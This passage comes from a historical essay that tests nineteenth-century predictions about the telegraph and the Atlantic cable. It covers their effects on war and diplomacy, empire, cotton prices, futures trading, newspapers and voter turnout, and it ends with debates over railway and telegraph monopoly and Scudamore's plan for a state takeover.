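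### The Trent affair

On November 8, 1861, a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The warship's captain, Charles Wilkes, acted without orders. Letters could take four weeks or more to cross the Atlantic. The American minister in London learned of the seizure only in late November, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*. Britain demanded the envoys' release and an apology, and sent troops to Canada. The demand reached Washington in the second half of December, and Abraham Lincoln's government released the men within about ten days.

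*The Times* concluded that the two countries had nearly fought "because we had not a telegraph across the Atlantic", according to an article in The New York Review of Books. Field used the affair to find new investors. William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, wrote to him in 1866 that he trusted the finished cable would serve as a treaty of neutrality.

With a cable, Seward could have told London within a day or so that Wilkes had acted on his own. But in November American crowds were cheering Wilkes, and in early December the House of Representatives voted to thank him. If the British demand had arrived then, Lincoln would have found it much harder to give way. He needed time for tempers to cool before surrendering the prisoners, so the delay probably helped more than it hurt.

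The speed of the mail may also have mattered less than either argument assumes. *Lessons in Diplomacy* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2017) argues that the failures of the Crimean War had made the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, extremely cautious, and that the desire in Britain to avoid the expense of another war was growing.

### The Ems telegram

In July 1870 France objected when a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia became a candidate for the Spanish throne. The relative withdrew, but the French ambassador approached the king at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support the claim again. Wilhelm refused, and an aide telegraphed an account of the meeting to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, in Berlin. Bismarck shortened it so that the refusal sounded like an insult and gave it to the press that evening. France declared war six days later.

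TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that slower communication might have preserved peace. King Wilhelm would have written a letter, Bismarck would presumably have travelled to Ems to discuss it, and the king, who was 73 and did not want military glory, would probably have approved a careful reply. This is plausible, but Bismarck could have shortened a letter too. The telegraph helped him mainly because newspapers in several countries printed his version within a day, leaving diplomats little time to correct it. Carlisle had imagined a statesman using the telegraph to calm an opponent, not to provoke one as Bismarck did.

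### July 1914

By 1914 every European government had fast telegraph connections with the others. Shortly after midnight on July 29, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia telegraphed his cousin Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany to ask for help preventing a wider war. Facing History & Ourselves' *A Last-Ditch Effort to Prevent a War* notes that they wrote to each other in English. These conditions were about as good as Carlisle could have wanted, since two related rulers were explaining themselves within hours in a language they shared. Germany still declared war on Russia on August 1.

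CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) argues that the telegraph made the crisis worse because diplomats used to a slower pace could not cope with so many messages, and because the cousins' telegrams crossed, adding to the confusion. Steury (2004), in a review titled *Under the Wire*, disagrees that speed was the problem, since Austria-Hungary waited more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand before sending Serbia an ultimatum.

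His point is convincing for those first weeks but not for what followed. The ultimatum of July 23 gave Serbia 48 hours to reply, and by August 4 five great powers were at war. Some messages were out of date by the time governments answered them, though mobilisation timetables probably put governments under more pressure than the telegraph did.

Historians also disagree about whether more time would have helped. Reviews in History's *July Crisis* explains that some blame the Kaiser and his generals, while others blame a breakdown of the international system or of diplomacy. Slower messages would only have postponed a war that German leaders wanted, but a few more days might have prevented one they blundered into.

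Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram on July 28, 1914. An American consular official in Budapest had sent Washington a warning of war on July 13, but he had to save money, so he sent it by letter, and it arrived on July 27.

### Did speed help or harm?

In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Nickles compared diplomacy before and after the telegraph, examining the War of 1812, the *Trent* affair and a German telegram of 1917. He argued that the faster pace led statesmen to make more emotional decisions. Public opinion, which had usually formed after a crisis was over, could now influence the outcome, and it was often warlike. Foreign ministries also took over decisions that ambassadors had once made.

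Publishers Weekly notes that Nickles did not think the telegraph always took away diplomats' independence. Nickles also recognised that cost limited its use. In November 1866 Seward sent one coded telegram to France by the new cable and was horrified to learn that it cost $19,540.50, about three times his annual salary. Steury thinks Nickles took diplomats' complaints about the telegraph too seriously, since most governments still hesitated to ignore a senior ambassador.

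Three or four famous crises cannot show whether the telegraph generally made war more or less likely. Using data from 1849 to 1914, *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts* (Cho, 2023) compared pairs of states that had gained a telegraph connection with similar pairs that had not, and counted their military disputes over periods of one to ten years. A connection had no reliable effect on conflict overall. After five years, connected pairs had slightly more disputes that went no further than threats or displays of force.

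Cho did find that Britain, Germany and the United States had more conflict with states that depended on their telegraph networks. He thinks they gained a military advantage because they could read or block other countries' messages. But they were also among the world's strongest industrial powers, which could explain the pattern equally well. His overall result is evidence against Carlisle, but it gives little support to the idea that the telegraph caused major wars.

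### One people

According to Picker's *Threads across the Ocean*, Field told potential investors that the cable would promote the unity of the "Anglo-Saxon race". When the permanent cable opened in 1866, writers reused much of the verse and prose of 1858 with slight changes, although the American Civil War had been fought in between. Richard Horne wrote the poem "The Great Peace-Maker" for the Channel cable in 1851 and published a different version for the Atlantic cable in 1872. France and Prussia had just fought a war by then, even though they had been connected by telegraph for about twenty years.

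Britain and the United States did stay at peace, as they had since 1815, and eventually became allies. Telegraph cables contributed to the alliance in a way nobody had forecast. In August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's transatlantic cables, so German diplomats had to send messages over lines the British could tap. In early 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offered Mexico the return of its lost territories if it joined the war against the United States. American newspapers published the telegram on March 1, and Congress declared war on Germany about five weeks later. German submarine attacks were a more important cause, but the telegram turned many Americans against Germany.

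### Holding an empire together

Officials expected the telegraph to strengthen the British Empire, and for several decades it did. In 1854 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India, wrote that messages between Calcutta and Bombay now took less than a day instead of a month. After the rebellion of 1857 one official said that the telegraph had "saved India".

A fast connection between India and London took longer to establish. From 1865 a telegram through the Ottoman Empire took more than six days on average, and one through Russia and Persia took 17 days. Twenty words cost £2 17s, and many operators knew little English and garbled the text. In 1870 a British company completed an undersea line that cut the time to six hours. As on the Atlantic, most people could not afford it, so Gannett's idea of people who talk together daily did not apply to them.

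In 1887 John Henniker Heaton, a member of Parliament, predicted that the British Empire would escape the fate of Rome because it had the post and "two or three slender wires" to hold it together. Telegrams were expensive, and he campaigned for years, without success, to make them cheap across the empire.

The physicist William Thomson, who had helped make the Atlantic cable work, made a more specific claim that July, at a celebration of the telegraph's fiftieth anniversary. He pointed out that complaints from Dublin could now be sent to London at 462 words a minute, and argued that this showed the "utter scientific absurdity" of any need for a separate Irish parliament. Irish nationalists wanted Home Rule, a parliament in Dublin for Irish affairs, and a bill to create one had failed the year before. Thomson was born in Belfast and had left Gladstone's party over the issue.

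But nationalists wanted the power to make decisions, which faster communication with London did not give them. Thomson's argument would equally have justified governing London from a parliament in Dublin, since the telegraph worked in both directions. Northern Ireland got its own parliament in 1921, and the rest of the island left the United Kingdom in 1922. Nationalists also used the telegraph in 1916, when sympathisers at the cable station on Valentia, the island where Carlisle had promised peace, sent coded news of the Easter Rising to New York.

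Indian nationalists benefited from British communications in much the same way. In 1905 Bengalis began a boycott of British goods to protest the division of their province. News of the boycott spread across India by post and telegraph, helped by lower press telegram rates that the colonial government had introduced. Mohandas Gandhi's colleagues later used telegrams and letters to keep in touch with the movement's regional offices. Headrick concludes that the new means of communication made nationalism possible in such a large and varied country. This may be too strong, since most of Spain's American colonies had won independence by the 1820s without telegraphs or railways.

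Headrick also emphasises the news of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, which excited many educated Indians. Bektaş thinks he gives far too much weight to one piece of news, but accepts that both rulers and their opponents used the telegraph. In the Ottoman Empire, Sultan Abdülhamid II had a telegraph office in his palace, so he could receive reports from his spies there and dismiss a distant governor almost at once. The Young Turks, who ended his reign in 1909, organised their movement over the same network, and one of their leaders, Talat Pasha, had started as a telegraph clerk. In 1915 Ottoman officials used the telegraph to organise the massacres of Armenians.

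| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, 1850: Britain and France will keep the world at peace | Right about cooperation, wrong about peace | Far too strong | No date given | All nations: mostly wrong |
| Thoreau, 1854: faster messages will not improve people | Right | Underestimated practical uses | No date given | Not stated |
| Morse, 1856: a universal union | Weakly right | Far too strong | No date given | All nations: wrong, since Britain gained most |
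| Carlisle, 1857: no excuse for war across the Atlantic | Right for Britain and America, wrong for Germany and America | Far too strong | No date given | Both continents: partly right |
| Gannett, 1858: practical unity of the human race | Weakly right | Far too strong | No date given | Ordinary people: mostly wrong, because of the cost |
| Heaton, 1887: cables and post will preserve the empire | Right for some decades, then wrong | Too strong | No date given | Britain: right at first |
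| Thomson, 1887: Ireland will not need a parliament | Wrong | Wrong | No date given | Ireland: wrong |

### Sales talk or sincere belief?

Bektaş judges that by the 1890s the telegraph had broadly fulfilled its commercial, political and military promises, but that its promises of peace, equality and moral improvement remain unfulfilled. The one modest counterpart to Morse's universal union was the International Telegraph Union, which twenty European states founded in 1865 to agree on common rules and rates. Bektaş notes that many regard it as the first modern intergovernmental organisation. Austria and Prussia were both members when they went to war with each other in 1866.

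Some historians treat the grand promises mainly as advertising, which promoters used to win confidence in an unproven technology and distract from its problems. Field's appeal to investors and Morse's speech are good evidence for this. Newspapers also profited from the excitement, since they sold the news the wires carried.

Bektaş replies that some believers had no stake in the telegraph. He cites Edward Copleston, an English bishop who saw a demonstration in 1840 and wrote in his diary that he could hardly sleep. A private diary is good evidence of sincerity, but Copleston predicted only "incalculable change in human affairs", which could have included war. Gannett is a better example, because he forecast an end to hatred and had no known financial interest in the cable.

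Gannett had much less to gain from optimism than Morse did, but his forecast was no more accurate, so self-interest cannot be the main reason the peace forecasts failed. The assumption that wars come from misunderstanding misled both men. Even Morse later became more cautious. In 1871 he still called the cable an advocate for peace, but he admitted that it could not by itself calm "the angry waves of human passions".

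## The telegraph, markets and newspapers

Merchants and newspaper editors made narrower forecasts about the telegraph than preachers and diplomats did. They wrote about prices, speculators and the future of the daily paper. Economists have since tested several of these forecasts against market reports, shipping lists and election returns.

### Level prices

On July 30, 1866, two days after the permanent Atlantic cable carried its first message, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would "tend to equalize prices" and remove "an element of uncertainty" from trade in bonds and goods. If cotton costs much more in Liverpool than in New York, a merchant can profit by buying it in New York and selling it in Liverpool, but only if he knows both prices. His purchases raise the New York price and his sales lower the Liverpool price, until the gap just covers the cost of shipping.

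Overland telegraph lines had already linked grain markets. In 1846, according to Nonnenmacher, wheat and corn prices in Buffalo lagged those in New York City by four days. By 1848 a telegraph line connected the two cities, and their prices moved together.

In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) tested the *Evening Post*'s forecast on cotton, which made up more than half of American exports. She collected daily prices for one grade, "middling American", from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*. Her data cover 604 working days, from one year before the cable to one year after. The newspapers also printed freight rates, the number of bales shipped and the latest foreign prices with their dates, so she could tell how old each city's news was on any given day.

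Telegraph companies, like railway companies, usually built where trade was already growing. The Atlantic cable is a better test of the telegraph's effects because nobody could have planned around when it would open. After nearly ten years of failures, few people trusted the next attempt, and the weather determined how fast the ship could lay the cable. When it succeeded, news suddenly crossed the ocean much faster, but cotton still went by ship.

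In 1865, the year before the transatlantic cable, slow news left Americans selling cotton for nine days at a price that did not reflect what buyers in Liverpool would pay. On September 30, merchants in Liverpool learned that Manchester's yarn market was improving and that cotton stocks were smaller than they had thought. The Liverpool price rose from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. A steamer reached New York on October 2, but it carried prices from September 23. News of the higher demand did not arrive until October 9, when the New York price jumped and merchants bought an unusually large amount for export.

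| | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of news, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| Average price gap, in pence a pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of the gap (how widely it swung) | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Average exports from New York to Liverpool, in bales a day | 460 | 632 | +37% |

Cotton became cheaper in these two years as supplies recovered from the Civil War, so the average gap fell only from about 16 percent of the New York price to 14 percent. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because 83 percent of transport costs depended on the cotton's weight rather than its value, and she reports that her results also hold for proportional differences. The fall in the variance is much too large for cheaper cotton to explain.

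She also checked whether something else had changed in the summer of 1866. The results were almost the same when she subtracted transport costs, allowed for the amount of cotton reaching New York, and left out four weeks in May when the threat of war between Austria and Prussia stopped exports. As another test, she used the delays in news that occurred when storms held up mail steamers or the cable broke. Over the two years, each extra day that news took to arrive raised the variance of the price gap by about 23 percent. When she allowed for the general difference between the two years, the estimate fell to 15 percent and became less certain.

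Exports rose because merchants made fewer mistakes. In Steinwender's model, stale news led them to underestimate high demand in Liverpool and send too little. When demand was very low they sent nothing, however old their news was, so the errors did not balance out. The variance of daily exports also rose by 114 percent after the cable, because merchants could now respond to each change in demand.

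### What the cable was worth

To put a value on these better decisions, Steinwender compared the price in Liverpool when a shipment arrived with the price in New York when it had left. A large gap meant that merchants should have sent more. For each day she calculated a minimum loss:

loss ≥ (price gap after transport costs)² ÷ 2(b_D + b_S)

Here b_D is how steeply the Liverpool price fell as more cotton arrived, and b_S is how steeply the New York price rose as merchants bought more. The loss depends on the square of the gap, so large gaps count disproportionately. With a gap of 2 pence on each of two days, the squares add up to 8. With no gap on one day and 4 pence on the next, the average is the same but the squares add up to 16, so the loss is twice as large. This is why steadier prices accounted for three-quarters of the gain and a smaller average gap for only one-quarter.

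The annual loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000. The saving was worth 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports, with a plausible range of 4 to 13 percent. If other cotton ports gained as much as New York and no other goods gained, the saving was worth 3 percent of all American exports. Exports were less than a tenth of national income, so the gain to the whole economy was under a third of 1 percent, far less than most estimates for the railways. This estimate leaves out later benefits, such as Liverpool needing to keep less cotton in stock in the following years.

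The *Evening Post* had also mentioned bonds, which a trader could buy in one city and sell in another without waiting for a cargo. Hoag's *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows* follows one security that traded in both New York and London. Once the cable opened, the delay before one market reflected the other's news fell from ten days to none. Before then, traders had used the news from each ship so efficiently that Hoag could work out the length of the crossings from the prices alone. Steinwender cites Hoag's paper and Garbade and Silber's *Technology, communication and the performance of financial markets, 1840-1975* (1978) as evidence that the cable narrowed price differences in securities.

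Wache (2023) estimates that telegraph connections also more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain to the countries they reached. To separate the cables' effect from that of growing trade, he used the ruggedness of the seabed, which made some routes harder to connect but had no other obvious influence on investment.

The case that the telegraph evened out prices between markets is strongest for places with good transport. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) point out that the few studies of telegraphs and commodity prices compare countries separated by sea but linked by efficient shipping. British India had no such transport before the railways.

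### The profits of being first

Henry Field, whose brother Cyrus had promoted the cable, later wrote that it had brought "an end of the tribe of speculators" who profited because nobody knew the latest price across the ocean. His account, quoted in *A Web Around the World, Part 4* (2022), also describes importers who had ordered silk months ahead, or sent a ship to China for a year, and received far too much or too little. With the telegraph they could order what they needed. Steinwender's results support his point about importers, since most of the gain she measured came from better forecasts of demand.

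He was only half right about the speculators. A merchant could no longer profit from a newspaper that had come by a faster ship, but traders now competed for a lead of a few minutes. By 1889 eleven wires connected London and Paris, and at peak times more than 280 messages an hour passed between the two stock exchanges. Most senders were trying to buy a security in one city and sell it in the other before the prices converged. In the early twentieth century some Liverpool traders sent messages to continental Europe through New York. The route crossed the Atlantic twice, but its cables carried little traffic during the European morning, so it was faster than waiting for a direct line.

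Much of this effort may have been wasteful. Nonnenmacher observes that the first person in Buffalo to learn a New York price could make a good profit, but once everyone knew it, nobody was better off for having learned it quickly. In *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade* (1998), the economist Alexander Field argues that cheaper trading led stock exchanges and brokers to use more labour and capital over time. He doubts that society got as good a return from this as from using the telegraph to manage the movement of goods.

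The *Public Ledger* of Philadelphia was therefore more accurate than Henry Field when it wrote in August 1858 that the telegraph "may help speculation in commercial affairs". The futures market was the largest new field for speculation.

### Selling cotton still at sea

A futures contract is an agreement to deliver a standard quantity and grade of a commodity in a later month at a price fixed now. Rice merchants in Osaka used similar contracts in the eighteenth century. According to Financial History (2018), the Chicago Board of Trade introduced futures in May 1865, more than a year before the Atlantic telegraph cable opened. The cable gave merchants in ocean trade a reason to want them.

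For the first time, news regularly crossed the ocean much faster than goods. Engel (2015) argues in *Buying time* that futures helped merchants deal with this difference, because they could trade at once in cotton or grain that would arrive weeks later. Suppose a merchant ships 60 bales, or 24,000 pounds, of cotton to Liverpool and immediately sells futures for the same amount at 13 pence a pound. If the price has fallen to 12 pence when the ship arrives, he gets £100 less for his cotton than he had hoped, but he can buy back the futures for £100 less than he sold them for, which makes up the loss. If the price has risen, his loss on the futures cancels the extra money he gets for the cotton.

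The International Cotton Association's *Our History* credits a Liverpool broker, John Rew, with seeing the cable's potential and developing a system of hedging. Historians usually date the first transatlantic cotton futures to 1868 or 1869. The New York Cotton Exchange offered futures from about 1870, and New Orleans followed around 1882.

The cable removed one group of speculators but helped create a much larger one. A merchant who wanted to shed a risk needed someone to take it, and often that person was a speculator who never intended to handle any cotton. Stock tickers, which printed prices on paper tape, brought the latest quotations to brokers' offices far from the exchange. *Material Politics of Finance* notes that earlier scholars credited the ticker with "broad public participation" in financial markets. By the 1890s politicians in Europe and the United States were arguing over whether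 futures improved competition or merely served gamblers. In *Debating and Regulating Futures Trading in the Fin de Siècle*, Engel finds the dispute remarkably similar on both sides of the Atlantic.

### A few great houses

About two months after the cable opened, the American weekly *The Nation* made a bolder forecast, in an article reprinted in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power*. *The Times* of London had complained that the second daily mail had taken away merchants' afternoons and the telegraph their evenings, and that the cable would probably take their nights too. *The Nation* went further, expecting world commerce to "pass into the hands of a few great houses", run by half a dozen heads, and small dealers to become salaried clerks with less responsibility and so less strain.

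The magazine's editors now say that this came true "in every particular", which is too generous. Steinwender measured competition among cotton merchants with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of a trade. The index is 1 if a single firm has all the business and 0.05 if twenty firms have equal shares. For the cotton merchants it was around 0.05 both before and after the cable. This is good evidence that the cable did not concentrate the cotton trade at once, but one year is far too short to test the forecast.

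The evidence for later decades is thin. Hall (2017), in *Liverpool's Cotton Importers c. 1700 to 1914*, finds that by the end of the century the port's largest cotton importers dealt in little besides cotton, and that the trade's prosperity had attracted companies from elsewhere. These specialists don't much resemble the vast combinations that *The Nation* imagined. Some middlemen did lose their separate role. Liverpool brokers began to import cotton themselves, importers began to sell without brokers, and the two groups formed a joint association in 1881. There seem to be no figures for the share of the trade that the biggest firms held.

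*The Nation* had good reason to expect concentration, because telegrams were expensive. *A Web Around the World, Part 4* puts the early rate at $7.50 a word, when a skilled craftsman might earn $10 a week, so a small merchant could hardly afford private news from Liverpool. But the cotton exchanges had newsrooms that supplied merchants with Reuter's Telegram, a news digest that included foreign cotton prices, free of charge. Because merchants shared the most important news, a merchant's size mattered less than you would expect from the price of a telegram.

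The forecast was more accurate for industries where one firm could control goods from supplier to customer. According to Nonnenmacher, the telegraph and refrigerated railway cars, introduced in 1874, let meatpackers slaughter cattle in cities such as Chicago and ship the beef east for half the cost of shipping live animals. A handful of companies soon dominated the business, taking trade from local slaughterhouses. The historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that the railway and the telegraph together made such companies possible, and that the companies relied on a new class of salaried managers. *The Nation* had foreseen the salaried jobs, though it is doubtful that many of these managers were former dealers.

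Trading also became concentrated in fewer places, though not necessarily in fewer firms. By 1910 the New York Stock Exchange handled 90 percent of American bond trades and two-thirds of share trades. In Britain, a manager of the Liverpool Stock Exchange estimated that Liverpool sent London twenty times as much business as it received in return. Brokers in smaller cities lost trade to the New York and London exchanges, where many firms competed.

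### Bennett and the "mere newspapers"

James Gordon Bennett, the founder and editor of the *New York Herald*, predicted that the telegraph would kill newspapers that only circulated news, though he is often said to have meant all newspapers. Many famous quotations from the period have no source, but Readex's *Defying Destiny* traces this one to the *Herald* of May 17, 1845, a year after Morse's line opened. Bennett wrote that "mere newspapers" would have to "submit to destiny, and go out of existence". He thought magazines and papers with some special character might escape, and that journalism with "intellect, mind and originality", in which he included the *Herald*, would become more influential than ever.

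In the 1830s, New York papers sent fast boats to meet incoming ships, and Bennett agreed to pay one source $500 for every hour by which the *Herald* beat its rivals to European news. With the telegraph, news would reach the telegraph office first, and editors would have to queue for it with everyone else. Merchants could also send each other private telegrams and stop buying newspapers. The *Alexandria Gazette* likewise expected papers to be left explaining the causes and effects of news that readers already had.

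Both papers overlooked the difference between sending news to a city and delivering it to the people who lived there. A telegraph operator sent a message to one office at a time. Telegraphing an election result to 20,000 people individually would have been too expensive, but a newspaper could pay for one telegram and print the news 20,000 times. The telegraph therefore made newspapers more useful, and they sold more copies.

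The United States census counted 138 daily newspapers in 1840, 254 in 1850 and 971 in 1880, a sevenfold increase while the population tripled. Cheaper paper and faster presses also contributed to this growth, not just the telegraph, but the figures rule out mass closures. Bennett's own paper prospered by selling the plain news he had considered doomed. It had 63 reporters in the field during the Civil War, according to Gale's *information is speed*.

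### Who supplied the news

The editors were right that nobody could keep the old lead in news for long. In the late 1840s several New York dailies responded by sharing the cost of telegraphed news, an arrangement that grew into the Associated Press. In France, Charles-Louis Havas had founded a news agency in the 1830s and used pigeons to bring the morning's British papers to Paris by three in the afternoon. Revolutions in Communication reports that he was the first to use the telegraph when it reached France in 1845, and that his agency was the world's largest for almost a century.

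Sharing made news cheaper for members and gave them power over non-members. A member of the Associated Press could usually stop a local competitor from joining until 1945, when the Supreme Court struck down the rules that allowed this. The agency also had favourable terms from Western Union, which dominated American telegraphy. In 1870 Havas, Reuters in London and Wolff in Berlin agreed to divide much of the world into territories where each would have the sole right to sell news. Bennett had been right to worry about control of the news supply, though in America newspapers owned the agency that controlled it.

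Agencies also changed what the papers printed. Shaw (1967) notes that an agency sold the same political reports to papers of opposing parties, which gave it a reason to avoid taking sides. As a result, papers printed more plain reporting, whereas Bennett and the *Alexandria Gazette* had expected them to survive on opinion.

Small weeklies benefited too, although they could rarely afford telegrams. The post office let editors exchange papers for free, so a weekly could copy Washington news from the nearest city daily that had received it by wire. After the telegraph reached St. Louis, the *Boon's Lick Times*, published 120 miles away, printed its Washington news about ten days sooner.

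### Faster news and more votes

Economic research on American elections from 1840 to 1852 has used this copying to measure the telegraph's political effect. It relies on each county's distance from the nearest daily newspaper with a wire to Washington. Suppose a farming county is 700 miles from Washington and 100 miles from a city with a daily paper. When the telegraph reaches that city, the distance that news from Washington must travel by older means falls from 700 miles to 100, although nothing in the county itself has changed. Researchers can then compare the change in the county's turnout with the change in other counties in the same state.

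A reduction in distance of about 260 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by an estimated 3.2 percentage points. The effect was larger in counties that already had a newspaper in 1840, which suggests that voters got the news through newspapers. The shorter distance did not noticeably help either party. The estimates account for access to railways, but a study of four elections cannot rule out the effects of every other change in a decade of rapid growth.

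Among 102 small-town weeklies, those with better access to telegraphed news printed more about Congress, the presidency and the division between North and South over slavery. Following the same national debate did not make readers more united, although Ezra Gannett and others had hoped in 1858 that it would.

The *Philadelphia North American* had forecast in late 1845 that the telegraph would increase "the appetite for news". Bennett agreed that faster news would make people more interested in public affairs. He was right, but oddly he did not expect this interest to lead people to buy more newspapers.

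### New trades on the same wires

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett, 1845: "mere newspapers" will die | Wrong | Wrong | No date given | Papers with original opinions: wrong, since plain news sold well |
| *Philadelphia North American*, 1845: more appetite for news | Right | No amount given | No date given | Not stated |
| *Public Ledger*, 1858: the telegraph may help speculation | Right | No amount given | No date given | Speculators: right |
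| *New York Evening Post*, 1866: the cable will level prices | Right | No amount given | No date given, though it began at once | Trade between America and Europe: right |
| *The Nation*, 1866: a few great houses will control commerce | Right in some industries, unproven in trade | Too strong | No date given | Heads of large firms gain, small dealers lose: partly right |

Bennett and *The Nation* both correctly predicted that merchants and editors who made their living by getting scarce news early would lose that income. But they assumed that demand for news and trade would stay about the same, so any business the telegraph took over would be lost to everyone else. The same assumption had misled people who expected railways to make horses redundant. When news became cheap and plentiful, customers paid agencies to gather it and exchanges to help them manage the risks that remained. An editor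 in 1845 could foresee the losses more easily than the gains, because most of the businesses that would depend on fast news did not yet exist.

Railway companies were just as slow to see how the telegraph could help them. Nonnenmacher reports that until 1851 American railways regarded telegraph wires beside the track as a nuisance, because they sometimes sagged and caused accidents. Managers then began using the wires to monitor trains, so that traffic could run safely in both directions on a single line. One estimate puts the cost of laying a second track across the whole American network in 1893 at $957 million, nearly eight times the book value of Western Union.

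James Gordon Bennett Jr., who took over the *Herald* in 1866, saw more of the opportunity than his father had. He helped found the Commercial Cable Company in the 1880s and laid two Atlantic cables of his own to compete with the existing ones.

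## Forecasts about monopoly and state ownership

James Morrison, the member of Parliament who later projected railway profits for the 1870s, expected competing railways to fight price wars and then agree on common rates. Half a century later, the Atlantic cable companies did this. James Gordon Bennett Jr.'s company started a price war in the mid-1880s, and in 1888 the rivals agreed on a common rate of a shilling a word.

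### One best line

On May 17, 1836, according to Hansard, Morrison told the Commons that one route between any two towns is better than all the others, and that the first company would probably take it. A second company would have to build on worse ground and raise a huge sum, perhaps £5 million or £6 million between London and Liverpool. The first could cut its charges until the threat had passed and then raise them again. If the second line opened anyway, the two companies would come to an understanding, as London's water companies had. After a fierce contest, those companies had divided the city into districts, and each charged what it could in its own.

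High fixed costs make such agreements likely. Suppose interest and maintenance on a railway cost £50,000 a year, and each of its 500,000 passengers costs another shilling to carry. The fixed cost is two shillings a passenger, so the company must charge three shillings to break even. If an identical second line takes half the passengers, each company must charge five. But a company with empty seats gains from any extra passenger who pays more than one shilling, so the two may cut fares until both lose money. They then have good reason to fix a price together or merge.

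Acts of Parliament already set maximum tolls, but Morrison thought these limits gave little protection, because a fair toll would become exorbitant as traffic grew and engines improved. Shares in the Loughborough Canal, for example, had cost about £143 and paid at least £90 a year. He proposed that Parliament either limit dividends or revise each railway's tolls every twenty years. Lord Stanley agreed that railways "must always be a virtual monopoly" and supported revising the tolls. Another member, Gisborne, thought Morrison underestimated competition. The Spectator objected that companies could evade a limit on profits, and that a limit they couldn't evade would leave them no motive to improve.

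Morrison had assured the House that revising tolls would not discourage any sound project. Hansard records that in July Sir Robert Peel presented a petition from shareholders in the Birmingham and Derby Railway against the resulting bill, and said that some investors were already selling. Morrison withdrew the bill.

### Gladstone's option

William Gladstone's Railway Act of 1844 gave the state an option to buy any line authorised from then on, once it was 21 years old. The price was 25 times the line's average annual profit over the previous three years, though a company earning less than 10 percent on its capital could ask an arbitrator for more. If a line earned 10 percent or more, the government could revise its charges instead of buying it. John Bright, a radical member of Parliament, complained of "such extraordinary powers", according to Hansard, and the companies had the bill weakened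 before it passed.

By 1865, when the government could first use its option to buy some of the lines, British and Irish railways were paying an average dividend of 4.46 percent on £455 million of capital. Buying the whole system at 25 times its annual profits would have cost about £500 million, roughly seven times the government's annual revenue. A royal commission advised against buying, and the state did not take over the railways until 1948, on different terms.

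Morrison had kept up his campaign, leading a parliamentary inquiry in 1846. Odlyzko says he used a subterfuge to get his personal recommendations issued as an official document. He also worked with *The Times* on a series of letters signed "Cato", one of which claimed that £15,000 of the £34,000 spent on each mile of railway had been unnecessary. He had warned in 1836 that rival lines would waste capital, and Mark Casson's design for a network a third shorter supports that warning. But Morrison also complained in 1846 that "very large masses of people" had only roundabout routes, and he wanted direct lines between cities, so a network he planned might have wasted money too.

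He was right about mergers. The London and North Western, formed in 1846, was for a time the largest company in Britain, and from 1854 the North Eastern had no rival in most of its region. In 1872 a parliamentary committee concluded that competition between railways could not be relied on to last. Parliament set up a railway commission in 1873, passed a law in 1894 that made it hard to raise freight rates, and in 1921 ordered about 120 companies to merge into four.

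Morrison was wrong about profits. British railways never paid dividends close to those of the best canals, mainly because they had spent so much capital, some of it on building lines into one another's territory.

American railways also merged. Henry George warned about one company's power in California, and others gave similar warnings in the Midwest, where several states set maximum rates in the 1870s. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required rates to be reasonable and banned pools, in which companies shared out traffic or receipts. The ban gave railways another reason to merge, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's mileage. Yet the average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell by more than half between 1870 and 1900, so forecasts of monopoly were more accurate about ownership than about prices.

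### Morse and the Post Office

Samuel Morse feared a private monopoly of his own invention. In February 1838 he wrote to Francis O. J. Smith, a congressman who became his business partner, that a company of speculators with sole control of the telegraph could enrich itself and bankrupt thousands. He did not trust the government with sole control either. He wanted the government to buy his rights, run its own line and license private companies to build competing lines.

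In 1842 Morse forecast how much a telegraph wire could earn. A wire carrying 12 signs a minute for 18 hours a day would send 12,960 signs. At a cent each for distances up to 100 miles, it would earn about $130 a day, or $47,000 a year. This assumed that customers would use the wire's full capacity. The line between Washington and Baltimore took in only about $400 in its first six months of paid service and cost more than $3,000 to run. Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse* points out that nobody expected this line to pay, because the cities were only 40 miles apart and had good postal service. An extension to New York would have been a better test, but Congress twice refused to fund it.

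At the end of 1845 Morse offered the government his telegraph for $100,000, according to *Telegraph*, a short history of the Post Office's early role. Cave Johnson, the postmaster general, doubted that its revenue could cover its costs at any rate of postage. As a congressman in 1843, he had mocked the grant for Morse's line by proposing to spend half of it on mesmerism. But he also warned that it was unsafe to leave so powerful an instrument in private hands without legal control. He was wrong about the revenue but had a good case for legal control. Congress did not buy the telegraph.

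Private companies then built many lines, often side by side, and Western Union bought up the weaker ones. The owners of the leading patents pooled them in 1859. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large rivals, which left it with almost no competition nationwide. Morse had foreseen the monopoly in 1838, but its customers did better than he had feared, as the average price of a Western Union telegram fell from about a dollar in the late 1860s to about 30 cents in the late 1890s.

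In 1866 Congress also required telegraph companies that wanted to build along post roads to give the government an option to buy them. The government could buy them after five years, at a price set by appraisers, but it never did.

### Scudamore's estimates

In Britain the state did buy the telegraphs. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had complained since 1856 that telegrams were too expensive, and newspapers disliked the telegraph companies, which supplied their news. The Post Office asked Frank Scudamore, its second secretary, to study a state takeover. He recommended a state system that would charge a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country.

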